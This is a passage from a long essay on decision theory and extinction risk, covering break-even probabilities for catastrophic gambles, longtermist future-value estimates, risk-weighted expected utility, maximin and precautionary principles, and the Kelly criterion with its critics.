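| 0.1% risk every century | 8.2 trillion | 1.2 in 10 million |
| Bostrom's estimate | 10¹⁶ | 1 in 10 billion |
| Kent's estimate | 10¹⁷ | 1 in 100 billion |

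At a constant risk of 20% a century, counting future lives makes the limit only five times stricter than counting deaths. A number anything like Bostrom's requires the risk to stay tiny for an extremely long time. Thorstad points out that even a 1-in-100-million chance of humanity lasting a billion years requires a risk below about two in a million per century. Yet many people who use such numbers think the present risk is far higher. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

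Thorstad re-examined an estimate that a $250 billion programme to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. When he included a 20% risk of extinction from all causes in each century, the estimated cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000.

The model is very simple, but several obvious changes to it still do not make reducing risk enormously valuable. At r = 20%, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half a century if value rises linearly over time, and 4.5 centuries if it grows with the square of time. If every century has the same value, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century forever is worth only five-ninths of a century.

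### Will the danger pass?

One change makes a much bigger difference. The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that a civilization becomes able to destroy itself before it has the wisdom to avoid doing so, and that those that get through this "time of perils" are then fairly safe. Suppose that the risk is r for T centuries, including this one, and then falls permanently to a lower level s. A cut in this century's risk is valuable mainly because it may let humanity reach the safe period, and that part of its value is

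fr × (1 − r)^(T − 1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The value of cutting this century's risk depends on how much the cut raises the chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries, and the value of a safe future. If the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 16 centuries. If the later risk is 0.01%, the cut is worth 160. But if the danger lasts for 50 centuries, it is worth about a tenth of a century at either level of later risk. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on surviving. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

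Danger might also return after a quiet period. In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán modelled this and found that a second dangerous period lowers the value of cutting risk today by only about a quarter under his default assumptions. How fast the future improves matters far more. In his model, replacing constant risk with a time of perils makes a one-year cut in risk about 18 times as valuable if every year is equally good, but about 160,000 times as valuable if value grows with the cube of time.

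Leopold Aschenbrenner gave one reason in 2020 to expect the danger to pass. He argued that as people grow richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so a rational society would spend more and more on safety until the risk was close to zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for that view but doubts it. Most of the feared risks come from new technology rather than consumption, and each country would prefer to let others pay for safety. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that deflects asteroids away from the Earth could also deflect them towards it.

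The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied that a 1% chance of an enormous future is enough, so nobody has to show that the risk will probably fall. Suppose we think there is a 99% chance that the risk will stay at 20% a century and a 1% chance that it will be one in a million. The expected number of centuries, counting this one, is then 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1,000,000, or about 10,000, and almost all of that comes from the unlikely hypothesis.

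In *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025), a post on his blog Reflective Altruism, Thorstad answered that a claim does not deserve a 1% chance just because someone has made it. The claim at issue is that the risk is very high now, will soon fall by a factor of 10,000 or more, and will then stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. He added that one could also invent a dictator named Carol who tortures everyone for just as long. Chappell replied in the comments that people start from different views of what is plausible, and that Thorstad could not treat his own as the default. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, another reply to Thorstad, cites Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years.

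Thorstad is right that a 1% chance of a safe future needs an argument, but so does any probability too low to matter. If a safe future would last a million centuries on average, it adds more than the five centuries we would expect anyway unless its probability is below about 5 in a million. It is hard to be that sure about the politics and technology of the next few hundred years. The argument for a large F therefore still holds in a weaker form, with most of F coming from a scenario that may be unlikely. Some people would object to relying on such scenarios at all, which is part of a wider dispute about very small probabilities.

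### Is it a loss never to be born?

These calculations treat a life that never begins as a loss. On a *person-affecting view*, our choices matter only for how they affect people who exist or will exist anyway. If humanity dies out, later generations never exist and so cannot be worse off. F then drops out of the formula, and the break-even probability for a million deaths goes back to 1.2 in 10,000. This objection applies however large the future might be. Thorstad sets it aside in his own calculations, but thinks that neutrality about creating happy people may outweigh even astronomical numbers of future lives.

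Kent anticipated this difficulty, asking of the lost generations, "a cost to whom?" He answered that the loss falls both on the people who never get to exist and on us, because we lose our successors, and he admitted that both answers raise problems. A person-affecting view can include the loss to us, since people care about their grandchildren and about work that others would have to finish. But including it can't replace F, because even if extinction were twice as bad for each victim as an ordinary death, the break-even probability would only halve.

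Kent also cited British policy on nuclear waste as support for counting future people. The policy requires at least as much protection for people living at any future time as for people today. This is weaker support than he supposed, because a duty to protect people who will exist doesn't imply a duty to ensure that there are future people.

The person-affecting view has serious problems, including one that Parfit made famous. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few centuries everyone alive will be someone who wouldn't have existed without it. If we bury waste carelessly and it poisons people 500 years from now, we haven't made them worse off as long as their lives are worth living, because they would never have existed under a more careful policy. Yet carelessness still seems wrong. Some philosophers reply that the prospect of a miserable life is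 a reason not to create someone, although the prospect of a happy life is no reason to create them. But if only the miserable lives count, any future that contains some of them looks worse than no future at all.

Someone who is unsure could give future lives partial weight. At 1% of the weight of present lives, an F of 10¹⁶ still counts as 10¹⁴, and the break-even probability for a million deaths is one in 100 million. But if the risk is 20% in every century, F is only about 33 billion, and 1% of that adds just 4% to the present population. Objections that are too weak on their own can therefore succeed in combination, and Thorstad's general strategy is to combine them.

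### If the future is bad

F can also be negative. The formula assumes that future lives are good on balance, and if they contain more suffering than happiness, extinction prevents a harm as well as causing one. If the expected value of the future were minus 4.1 billion lives, for instance, N + F would be half of N, and the break-even probability would double. If it were below minus 8.2 billion, the total would be negative, and the formula would favour extinction over survival even before counting the million deaths. Expected deaths would then no longer be a lower bound on the harm, as they were in Kent's argument. (One could still object to killing people against their will, whatever the future holds.)

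Forethought shows how easily this conclusion can follow if value has a ceiling but no floor. On that view, a pleasant utopia of a hundred billion people may already be close to the ceiling, but a civilization devoted to suffering could become worse with every star system it used, and about 10²² are within reach. Even a tiny chance of such a future would then outweigh the likely good ones. Forethought treats this as a problem for the idea of a ceiling, not as a recommendation.

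A reader of *Against Maxipok* doubted that the future would contain vast numbers of lives not worth living, because people who preferred death could choose it. The reader made an exception for suffering that someone creates deliberately as a threat. The reader's argument seems too hopeful about beings who have no such choice, such as farm animals today. Still, very bad futures seem less likely than very good ones, since few people want to create misery for its own sake. Whether that is enough to make extinction worse than its death toll depends partly on how averse one is to risk about the future as a whole.

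### When the certain loss affects the future too

The break-even formula also assumes that the certain loss ends with the L people who die. This is reasonable if the population soon recovers. If it never does, the victims' descendants are missing as well. Suppose that losing a fraction L/N of the population makes every later generation smaller by the same fraction. The certain loss then costs

L + (L/N)F = (L/N)(N + F),

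and dividing by N + F gives a break-even probability of L/N. This is the same as if F were zero, however long the future is. The special importance of extinction therefore depends on recovery, as it did in Parfit's comparison. Alexandrie and Eden (2025), in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, conclude that in standard population models it is not.

A disaster that kills a million people might also make later extinction more likely, for instance by starting a conflict between nuclear powers. Muñoz Morán's model allows for actions that raise the risk, and he gives the example of one that makes nuclear war more likely by contributing to political instability. To include this, let q be the amount by which the certain loss raises the probability of later extinction, compared with the branch in which the gamble turns out well. If extinction came after the people now alive had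 lived out their lives, it would cost F lives, so the break-even probability becomes

p = (L + qF) / (N + F).

A permanent decline in the quality of the future can be counted in the same way. If the certain loss reduces the value of each future life by a fraction d, it is worse by about dF.

How much the extra term matters depends on F. Suppose a million deaths raise the chance of later extinction by one in a million. If humanity already faces a 20% risk in every century, F is about 33 billion and the added risk is an expected loss of about 33,000 lives, which is small next to the million deaths. If F is 10¹⁶, the expected loss is 10 billion lives, and the break-even probability rises from one in 10 billion to about one in a million. With a future that large, the million deaths hardly affect the comparison, so the choice depends almost entirely on whether p is greater than q. Both are small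 probabilities of something that has never happened, and q is probably harder to estimate.

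## The case for giving worse outcomes extra weight

A person who gives no weight to later generations can still prefer a certain smaller loss to a gamble with the same expected deaths, because they think very bad outcomes deserve more weight than their probability gives them. They can count harm as growing faster than the number of deaths, give more weight to the worse outcomes, or consider only the worst case. To see what each method does without counting future lives, suppose for now that only the 8.2 billion people alive today matter.

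### Harm that grows faster than the death toll

The simplest method is to raise the number of deaths to a power. If d people die, let the harm be d^g, where g is a number above 1. A gamble with a probability p of killing N people then has an expected harm of pN^g. The certain loss of pN people, which has the same expected deaths, has a harm of (pN)^g. The gamble is therefore worse by a factor of

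pN^g / (pN)^g = p^(1 − g).

If g is 1.1 and p is one in a million, the factor is about 4. Option A, the small chance that everyone dies, is four times as bad as option B, in which 8,200 people die by lottery. The factor doesn't depend on the population, so Sunstein's one-in-a-million threat to 200 million people is also four times as bad as his 200 certain deaths. His coin flip between 400 deaths and none is only 7% worse than the 200 certain deaths, because its p is much larger.

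An exponent of 1.1 is mild. Doubling the death toll multiplies the harm by 2.14 instead of 2, and the last of 8.2 billion deaths adds about 11 times as much harm as the first. But the result is very sensitive to the exponent, g. A is only 15% worse than B if g is 1.01, but a thousand times worse if g is 1.5 and a million times worse if g is 2. Anyone who uses this method needs a reason to choose a particular value of g, and it is hard to see how to measure it.

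Kent argued that expected deaths are a lower bound on the harm because society is risk averse and N deaths are at least N times as bad as one, two principles he took to be standard in risk analysis. Both allow the exponent g to be exactly 1, and Kent did not choose a value for it, so his argument does not determine how much worse the gamble is.

Kent supported these principles with examples about money. People buy insurance even though the insurer expects to profit from them, and investors demand a higher expected return for a riskier investment. Economists who study climate disasters often reason similarly. As Rheinberger and Treich point out, they model society as one representative person who dislikes risks to total consumption, and presume that society should dislike catastrophes in the same way.

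The analogy between money and lives is weak. A family insures its house because losing $300,000 would be far more than a thousand times as bad for it as losing $300. The family would bear the whole loss, and each dollar matters more when it has fewer left. A death toll, by contrast, is spread across its victims. Each loses one life, and the millionth is no worse off because others have already died. The reasons for insuring a house therefore do not show that g should be above 1 when the losses are lives.

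A better argument for extra weight would point to something that only very large death tolls destroy. Sunstein's judgement about the threat to 200 million Americans is plausible because a country that lost two-thirds of its people might be unable to feed or govern the rest. But this extra harm falls on the survivors, so one could count it directly. A fixed exponent also describes such harm poorly, because it makes 200 deaths more than twice as bad as 100, although neither number threatens a country's survival.

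Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, gave three other reasons for precautions against the worst case. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians delay when the burdens of a precaution come now and the benefits come much later. And the probabilities may be unknown. The first two reasons describe biases against precautions, and fully correcting them would only bring us back to expected value. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein also argued that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should give something up now to keep open the option of preventing it later. This too is compatible with maximizing expected value, since the chance to learn more before deciding can be worth what is given up.

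### Risk-weighted expected utility

A second method changes the weight given to each outcome's probability and leaves the harm of the outcome unchanged. Lara Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, illustrates it with a choice of career. Suppose success as a musician is worth 10, success as a lawyer is worth 1, and failure at either is worth nothing. A student has a 10% chance of succeeding in music and a 99% chance of succeeding in law. Music school has an expected utility of 1 and law school 0.99, so under standard theory the student should choose music. Buchak thinks a reasonable student could choose law, because the values and probabilities of the outcomes do not settle how to trade safety against a chance of something much better.

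Her theory, *risk-weighted expected utility*, adds a risk function r to the utilities and probabilities. Let x₁ be the worst possible outcome, x₂ the next worst and so on, and let u(x) be the utility of x. Let P₂ be the probability of getting x₂ or better, P₃ the probability of getting x₃ or better, and so on. The value of the gamble is

u(x₁) + r(P₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + r(P₃)[u(x₃) − u(x₂)] + …

The calculation starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of getting at least that much. The function r never decreases and runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(x) = x, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r curves upwards, as r(x) = x² does, improvements that come only in lucky cases get less weight than their probability. With r(x) = x², law school is worth 0.98 and music school only 0.1. Law would still be the better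 choice even if success in music were worth 90.

Now apply r(x) = x² to option A, with a utility of −1 for each death. In the worst outcome 8.2 billion people die, and there is a probability of 0.999999 that nobody does. The value of A is

−8.2 billion + (0.999999)² × 8.2 billion ≈ −16,400.

Option A is thus as bad as 16,400 certain deaths, while B still counts as 8,200. More generally, a probability p of total loss gets a weight of 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p², which is almost exactly 2p when p is small. The weight roughly doubles because this risk function values a gamble at the average result of running it twice and keeping the worse outcome, and a rare disaster is about twice as likely to happen in two runs as in one. Option C, in which everyone faces a separate risk, counts as about 8,250 deaths, because the worse of two nearly identical tolls is only slightly higher than the average.

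Doubling the weight given to a disaster halves the break-even probability. If the certain loss is one million people, that probability falls from about 12 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. Counting future lives can lower it far more, by a factor of a million.

A more cautious risk function does not necessarily make much more difference. Buchak speculates that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half is close to the limit of what is reasonable. The function r(x) = x^2.5 nearly reaches that limit, giving 82% of the weight to the worse half, but it multiplies the weight of a small chance of total loss by only about 2.5.

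Other functions behave very differently. One example, r(x) = 1 − √(1 − x), gives the worse half only 71% of the weight, so it looks less cautious by Buchak's test. But it weights a probability p of total loss at √p, so a one-in-a-million chance counts as one in a thousand. The table compares these functions with the powers of d used earlier.

| Method | Certain deaths as bad as option A | Break-even probability for a million deaths |
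|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 8,200 | 1.2 in 10,000 |
| Harm d^1.1 | about 28,800 | 5 in 100,000 |
| Harm d² | 8.2 million | 1.5 in 100 million |
| r(x) = x² | 16,400 | 6 in 100,000 |
| r(x) = x^2.5 | 20,500 | 5 in 100,000 |
| r(x) = 1 − √(1 − x) | 8.2 million | 1.5 in 100 million |

Buchak's theory can therefore support a very wide range of break-even probabilities, depending on how much weight a reasonable person may give to the worst millionth of the possibilities. A rule about the worse half does not determine that weight.

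Her defence of the theory starts from two aims people have when choosing under uncertainty. *Prudence* is making sure the worse possibilities are not too bad or too likely, and *venturesomeness* is making sure the better ones are very good. She holds that no argument shows which aim should come first, so people may balance them differently within limits. It would be too cautious to give up music with a 98% chance of success, and too venturesome to pursue it with a 0.1% chance.

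The balance matters most for choices that people cannot repeat. Buchak compares a coin flip that pays $10 or nothing with a certain $4. Two people might reasonably disagree about a single flip, but over a long series the coin is almost certain to average close to $5 a flip, and nearly everyone would choose it. A gamble with everyone's life cannot be repeated many times, so a cautious attitude to risk is most relevant there.

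### Caution on behalf of others

A government that sets policy on extinction takes risks for other people, whose attitudes to risk may differ from its own. Buchak proposes a "Risk Principle", which says we should use a person's own attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise choose as if they had the most cautious reasonable attitude. In her example, a carpool driver finds that the back seatbelts are broken. The driver needs the passengers' permission to drive anyway, but not to fix the belts and arrive late, even if it turns out that all of them would have preferred to leave on time.

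Buchak applies the principle to a simplified choice about climate policy. Unrestricted emissions bring a 5% chance of severe warming, which is worth −10,000 to future people, and a 95% chance of an outcome worth 500. Limits on emissions reduce the chance of severe warming to 1%, but the other outcome is then worth 0. The expected values are −25 without limits and −100 with them, so a person who is neutral about risk would reject the limits. With r(x) = x^2.5, the risk-weighted values are about −764 without limits and −248 with them, so the limits are better. We do not know how future people feel about risk, so Buchak concludes that we should choose the limits for them.

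This argument does not easily apply to extinction. Buchak's future people exist under either policy and could complain about the risk we took for them, but people who are never born cannot.

Giving worse outcomes extra weight can also lead a planner to go against what all present people want, if they care only about surviving. Such people are indifferent between A and B, however cautious they are, so risk-weighting makes A worse only if the planner applies it to the total number of deaths. Suppose that B would kill 12,300 people instead of 8,200, which raises each person's risk to 1.5 in a million. Everyone who cares only about surviving would now choose A. Yet a planner with r(x) = x² would choose B, because A counts as 16,400 deaths under that weighting. A planner who rates harm as d^1.1 would also choose B.

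The philosopher Andreas Mogensen has raised a general form of this objection, and Richard Pettigrew's *Utilitarianism and risk* (2023) replies to it. Pettigrew, who has argued elsewhere that risk aversion favours human extinction because the future might contain vast suffering, accepts that a planner concerned with total welfare may override unanimous preferences. He holds that the planner owes the people affected a justification for the chosen attitude to risk, but not for each decision that follows from it. This position is consistent, but in the example the planner would have to tell everyone to accept a higher chance of dying to make the total more predictable, and people who care only about their own survival have little reason to agree. The planner's case is stronger if they also care whether humanity survives.

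### The sure-thing principle

Critics of Buchak also object that her theory lets irrelevant facts influence a choice. According to the *sure-thing principle*, if two options have the same result in some circumstances, that shared result should not affect which option is better. Risk-weighted expected utility can violate this principle, which expected utility always obeys.

Suppose that a storm will hit either the north or the south of a country, with equal chances, and officials must choose between two plans. If it hits the north, exactly 100 people die under plan 1, while under plan 2 there is a 40% chance that 200 people die and a 60% chance that nobody does. If it hits the south, the number of deaths is the same under both plans.

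If a southern storm would kill nobody, officials who use r(x) = x² consider plan 1 as bad as 75 certain deaths and plan 2 as bad as 72, so they choose plan 2. If a southern storm would kill 200 people, the figures are 175 and 182, so they choose plan 1. Their choice for the north depends on what would happen in the south, even though neither plan has any effect there. Officials who count expected deaths choose plan 2 in both cases.

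A defender of Buchak can reply that the southern deaths are relevant because they change the overall gamble. If a southern storm is harmless, plan 2 offers an 80% chance that nobody dies. If it kills 200, that chance falls to 30%, while plan 1 at least gives a 50% chance that the toll is below 200. People who care about the whole spread of outcomes will naturally respond to this. But they can no longer plan for the north without knowing about every other danger the country faces. Rachael Briggs made a related objection, that risk-weighting deprives people of a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Pettigrew also argued that only people who maximize expected utility are rational. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak (2015) rejected both arguments but conceded that they highlight some drawbacks of her theory.

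Breaking the sure-thing principle can also lead to waste when choices come in sequence. Suppose a southern storm would be harmless, and the officials choose plan 2 but then learn that the storm is heading north. Plan 1 now means 100 certain deaths, and they consider plan 2 as bad as 128. They would switch to plan 1 even if switching late meant five more deaths, or 105 in total. Those five people would die for no benefit, because only 100 would have died if the officials had chosen plan 1 at the start.

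Buchak holds that we should evaluate whole sequences of choices instead of judging each choice on its own. Officials who foresee the switch will compare plan 1, at 75, with choosing plan 2 and switching later, which comes to about 79. So they will choose plan 1 from the start and waste no lives. Alternatively, they could commit to plan 2 and refuse to reconsider.

These replies answer the charge that anyone can exploit such people, but a problem remains. The officials' first choice is to adopt plan 2 and keep to it. If they cannot bind themselves, they are better off by their own standard never hearing the forecast. A theory of rational choice has a real drawback if people who follow it should sometimes avoid free and accurate information. Letting harm grow as d^g avoids this problem because it is ordinary expected utility with a different scale of harm.

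### Looking only at the worst case

The most extreme way to favour worse outcomes is to consider only the worst outcome of each option. The *maximin* rule selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It doesn't require probabilities, so people often propose it for dangers of unknown probability. It ranks B above A, because at worst B kills 8,200 people and A kills everyone.

Maximin would still require choosing B if B killed everyone on Earth except one person. It ranks any certain loss short of the worst outcome above any chance of that outcome, so its break-even probability is zero. It also ranks C as low as A, because everyone could die in C too, and maximin ignores how unlikely that is.

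A related rule, *minimax regret*, is only slightly less extreme. It compares each option's outcome with the best available outcome in the same circumstances, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the gamble goes wrong, choosing it loses N − L more lives than the certain loss would have. If the gamble would have gone well, choosing the certain loss loses L more lives than the gamble would have. The rule therefore selects the certain loss whenever L is less than half of humanity, whatever the probability of extinction.

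Maximin has the opposite problem when every option carries some risk of extinction. An asteroid might wipe out humanity whatever a government does, so the worst case is always that everyone dies. Maximin then ranks a policy with a one-in-a-billion risk of extinction the same as a policy that is nearly certain to end in it. The rule could break ties by comparing the next-worst outcomes, but it would then choose A if an asteroid could kill everyone under either option, because the next-worst outcome is no deaths in A and 8,200 deaths in B.

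Supporters of maximin therefore limit it to special conditions. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner did this in 2006 with criteria that he took from John Rawls, who had used maximin to argue for principles of justice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* lists Gardiner's conditions:

- It is impossible to know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
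- The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

The last condition rules out the case against C, and the second stops a government from sacrificing almost everyone to avoid a tiny risk. But Gardiner's rule then doesn't apply to the choice between A and B, because we know the probabilities and no one should care little about the 8,200 lives that A will almost certainly spare. Buchak makes a similar point about climate policy. Maximin doesn't apply to most real decisions if it is limited to cases where the differences between non-disastrous outcomes are unimportant, and applying it more widely means ignoring things that matter.

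The condition about unknown probabilities reflects the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where people can assign probabilities to outcomes, and uncertainty, where they cannot. *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* treats such uncertainty as real and gives artificial intelligence as a possible source. But evidence often shows that one disaster is more likely than another, so not knowing a probability exactly is a poor reason to ignore it. In *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023), Buchak argues that concern for worse scenarios is a better basis for precaution than pessimism about unknown probabilities. A person can have that concern even when the probabilities are known, and can still give some weight to the better scenarios.

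### Precaution against catastrophe

A common version of the precautionary principle forbids risking a realistic catastrophe under uncertainty if avoiding it requires relatively little sacrifice. The philosopher Henry Shue has used such reasoning, with conditions like Gardiner's, to argue for rapid cuts in greenhouse gas emissions. Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, find the principle plausible but think it fits climate policy badly. Rawls imagined a choice between two well-defined options, one of which had an acceptable worst case. But nobody knows in enough detail what a working energy system without carbon emissions would look like or how to build one in time, and the measures against climate change may carry catastrophic risks of their own. If both options could end in catastrophe, a rule against risking catastrophe does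 not help choose between them.

The principle also needs some way to tolerate very small risks. Otherwise, as Stefánsson explains in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018), even the smallest increase in catastrophic risk could outweigh any benefit, however large. He considers two ways to relax the principle and proves that, under some fairly weak further assumptions, each violates a condition he thinks a good rule should satisfy. His proofs require only judgements that some outcomes are more likely than others, not exact probabilities.

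The first way is to overlook small differences in risk. Suppose that a government ignores any increase in the risk of extinction below one in a million. It could approve a thousand projects in turn, each of which adds slightly less than that and brings some benefit. It would regard each project as an improvement, but together they would add a risk of nearly one in a thousand. If the government compared the end of the series with the beginning, it would reject them all under the principle. Its preferences would therefore be circular, which violates *transitivity*, the condition that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then X is better than Z.

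The other way is to ignore the risk of extinction as long as it stays below a fixed threshold. This avoids circularity, but it can make separate decisions conflict with a joint one. If the threshold is one in a million and two new technologies each carry a risk of 6 in 10 million, each is acceptable by itself but the two together are not. A government applying the principle properly would have to evaluate together every policy and product it will ever consider, which Stefánsson says is not feasible. He grants that supporters could accept this problem, since it is less clearly irrational than circularity.

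There is good reason to assess extinction risks together anyway, because humanity has to survive all of them. A government could limit the total risk from new technologies and divide that limit among them, as it might divide a pollution limit among factories. But under a fixed limit, a total just below it would still count as harmless and a total just above it as intolerable, even if they differed by only one in a billion. Risk-weighted expected utility has no such jump, because the weight of a disaster rises smoothly with its probability.

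## The case for never staking everything

A gambler who stakes everything on every bet will eventually lose it all, even at very good odds. The blogger Scott Alexander uses this fact to argue against gambling with the whole world. In his example, a gambler starts with $1,000 and can bet once a day, double or nothing, on a coin that they guess correctly 75% of the time. Each dollar staked becomes $1.50 on average.

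Betting everything every day gives the largest average. After five days it is about $7,600, or 7.6 times the starting sum. But the gambler has only a 24% chance of winning all five bets and having $32,000, and otherwise has nothing. After 50 days the average is about $640 billion, but the chance of having any money is less than one in a million.

### How much to stake

John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake when the bets keep coming. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, imagined a gambler who gets early results over an unreliable private wire. Let w be the chance of winning an even-money bet, and f the fraction of their money that the gambler stakes each time. A win multiplies the money by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. Over many bets the share of wins settles close to w, so the logarithm of the money grows per bet by about

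w log(1 + f) + (1 − w) log(1 − f).

This is largest when f = 2w − 1, so the Kelly rule for the 75% coin is to stake half. The money then typically grows by about 14% per bet (1.5^0.75 × 0.5^0.25 ≈ 1.14). The table compares this with other stakes.

| Share staked each time | Growth of the average, per bet | Typical growth, per bet |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 4.6% |
| 50% | 25% | 14% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 7.6% |
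| 90% | 45% | −9% |
| 100% | 50% | −100% |

The average keeps rising with the stake because a few very lucky runs pull it up. Typical growth peaks when the gambler stakes half his money and turns negative above about 84%. Kelly showed that in an endless game, a gambler who always stakes the fraction that maximizes typical growth will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed fraction, and stay ahead.

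### Technologies that could destroy the world

Alexander was replying to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had argued against extreme hostility to AI development. Aaronson compared opponents of AI development to the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s. The activists felt certain they were saving the world, but they made nuclear power so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel instead.

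Alexander agrees about nuclear power, and thinks a faster programme would have been worth one or two more Chernobyls. He thinks science and technology are usually excellent bets, and society mostly recovered from leaded petrol and thalidomide. But he thinks this record supports only bets of much less than everything, and he regards pursuing a technology that could destroy the world as betting everything.

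He contrasts two series of ten gambles, each with an even chance of going well. In the first, the gambles are like nuclear power, and a few people die in accidents while everyone else lives in safety and abundance. In the second, any failure kills everyone, so humanity has a 1 in 1,024 chance of surviving. The even odds exaggerate the contrast, but the same reasoning applies at any odds. A failed reactor leaves the gains from other technologies in place, while extinction wipes out all earlier gains and prevents any later ones.

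Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defended nearly the opposite view in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022). He said that a utilitarian should be neutral about risks to social welfare. Cowen asked whether he would keep playing, double or nothing, a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the two Earths could not interact, since people might otherwise have settled the second one anyway. When Cowen said that repeated play would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried answered that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

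After ten rounds of this game, there is a 1 in 840 chance of having 1,024 Earths, and otherwise none are left. The average is about 1.2 Earths, so someone who cares only about the expected number should play. If it were possible to stake part of the Earth, the stake under Kelly's formula would be 2% a round.

The exchange became notorious after FTX collapsed. In March 2024, Judge Lewis Kaplan described Bankman-Fried as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth". Cowen reprinted the remark next to the interview in *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization* (2024). Bankman-Fried received a 25-year sentence for defrauding FTX's customers, as Confino reported in *Nate Silver charts the course of risk-taking* (2024), but a fraud conviction cannot show whether his answer to Cowen was right.

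Bankman-Fried also knew the Kelly rule and rejected it. Constantin's *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad* quotes a 2020 Twitter thread in which Bankman-Fried discussed a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake. Someone with $100,000 would stake about $10,000 under the Kelly rule, but he would have staked about $50,000. He reasoned that the rule suits people for whom each extra dollar matters less than the last, whereas he wanted to spend his money on global problems that cost trillions.

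Constantin replies that even huge donations have diminishing returns, because the best projects get money first. She also argues that Kelly's rule needs no assumption about the value of money, since it follows from betting repeatedly with whatever one has left. Her point about donations is convincing, but her claim about Kelly's rule is harder to assess, and physicists and economists have argued about it at length.

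### Averages over branches and growth over time

In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, the physicists Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) describe a coin toss that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 on heads and 0.6 on tails. Each toss raises average wealth by 5%. But a head and a tail multiply wealth by 0.9, so in the long run a player typically loses about 5% a toss. If many players start with $1 each, their average after 100 tosses is about $131, while the median player has about half a cent.

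They call a quantity *ergodic* if its average over time approaches its expected value. Wealth in this game isn't ergodic, but its growth rate is, so they propose that a rational person should maximize growth over time. In their view, an average over the branches matters only if people in different branches could share their winnings or if it shows what happens to one person over time. *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018) likewise calls the rising average irrelevant to a single gambler, who has no access to the infinite crowd of other gamblers it is taken over. This approach is called ergodicity economics.

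The rule against staking everything seems well suited to extinction risks, because humanity has only one history. If 839 out of 840 possible histories end in extinction, an excellent outcome in the remaining one is little comfort.

In *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020) reply that expected utility does not need parallel universes or long series. It weighs the possible outcomes of a choice, even one made only once, and nobody has to receive the average. People weigh outcomes that never happen whenever they decide under uncertainty. For example, a family can have good reason to insure its house against a fire that never happens, whether or not parallel universes exist.

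Doctor and colleagues also give an example in which maximizing growth leads to a bad choice. A person has $10,000 and faces three rounds. Under process A, every round divides the money by 1,000, which leaves a small fraction of a cent. Under process B, each round has a 1-in-10,000 chance of dividing the money by 10^200,000, and otherwise multiplies it by ten. B therefore has a more than 99.9% chance of producing $10 million. But the possible loss in B is so extreme that A has the higher average growth rate, so a person maximizing growth would choose A and lose almost all the money.

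Peters and Gell-Mann accept that their methods give little insight into one-off gambles, such as a coin toss after which the player will die whatever the result. A government that chooses once between options A and B faces a similar gamble, because it doesn't repeat the choice enough times for a typical growth rate to emerge.

### One attitude to risk among many

The Kelly rule maximizes typical growth, which is the same as maximizing the expected logarithm of wealth. It is therefore a special case of expected utility, in which each doubling of wealth is equally valuable. Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, considers an investor who divides money between shares and a safe asset. Suppose that shares return an average of 4 percentage points more per year than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%. An investor who follows the Kelly rule puts everything into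 shares. One with twice the risk aversion of the logarithm puts in half, and one with half that risk aversion borrows to invest twice what they own. Toda points out that this cannot persuade anyone who rejects expected utility. But it does show that an investor who accepts expected utility and has a different attitude to risk has no reason to follow Kelly.

A long series of bets does not change this. *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (Samuelson, 2011) reprints the economist Paul Samuelson's objection to the Kelly rule from the 1970s. He agreed that a Kelly investor is virtually certain to end up richer than others after enough rounds. But that does not make the Kelly strategy best for everyone, since a small chance of a very different result may matter a great deal to some people. Kelly had similarly conceded that if the game stops after a fixed number of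 bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke or rich.

Kelly also described a gambler whose wife allows him to bet one dollar a week but not to reinvest his winnings. This gambler should bet the whole dollar every week on the option with the highest expected return. A loss doesn't reduce the next week's bet, so his results add up instead of multiplying. The case for holding something back applies only if a loss reduces how much one can bet later.

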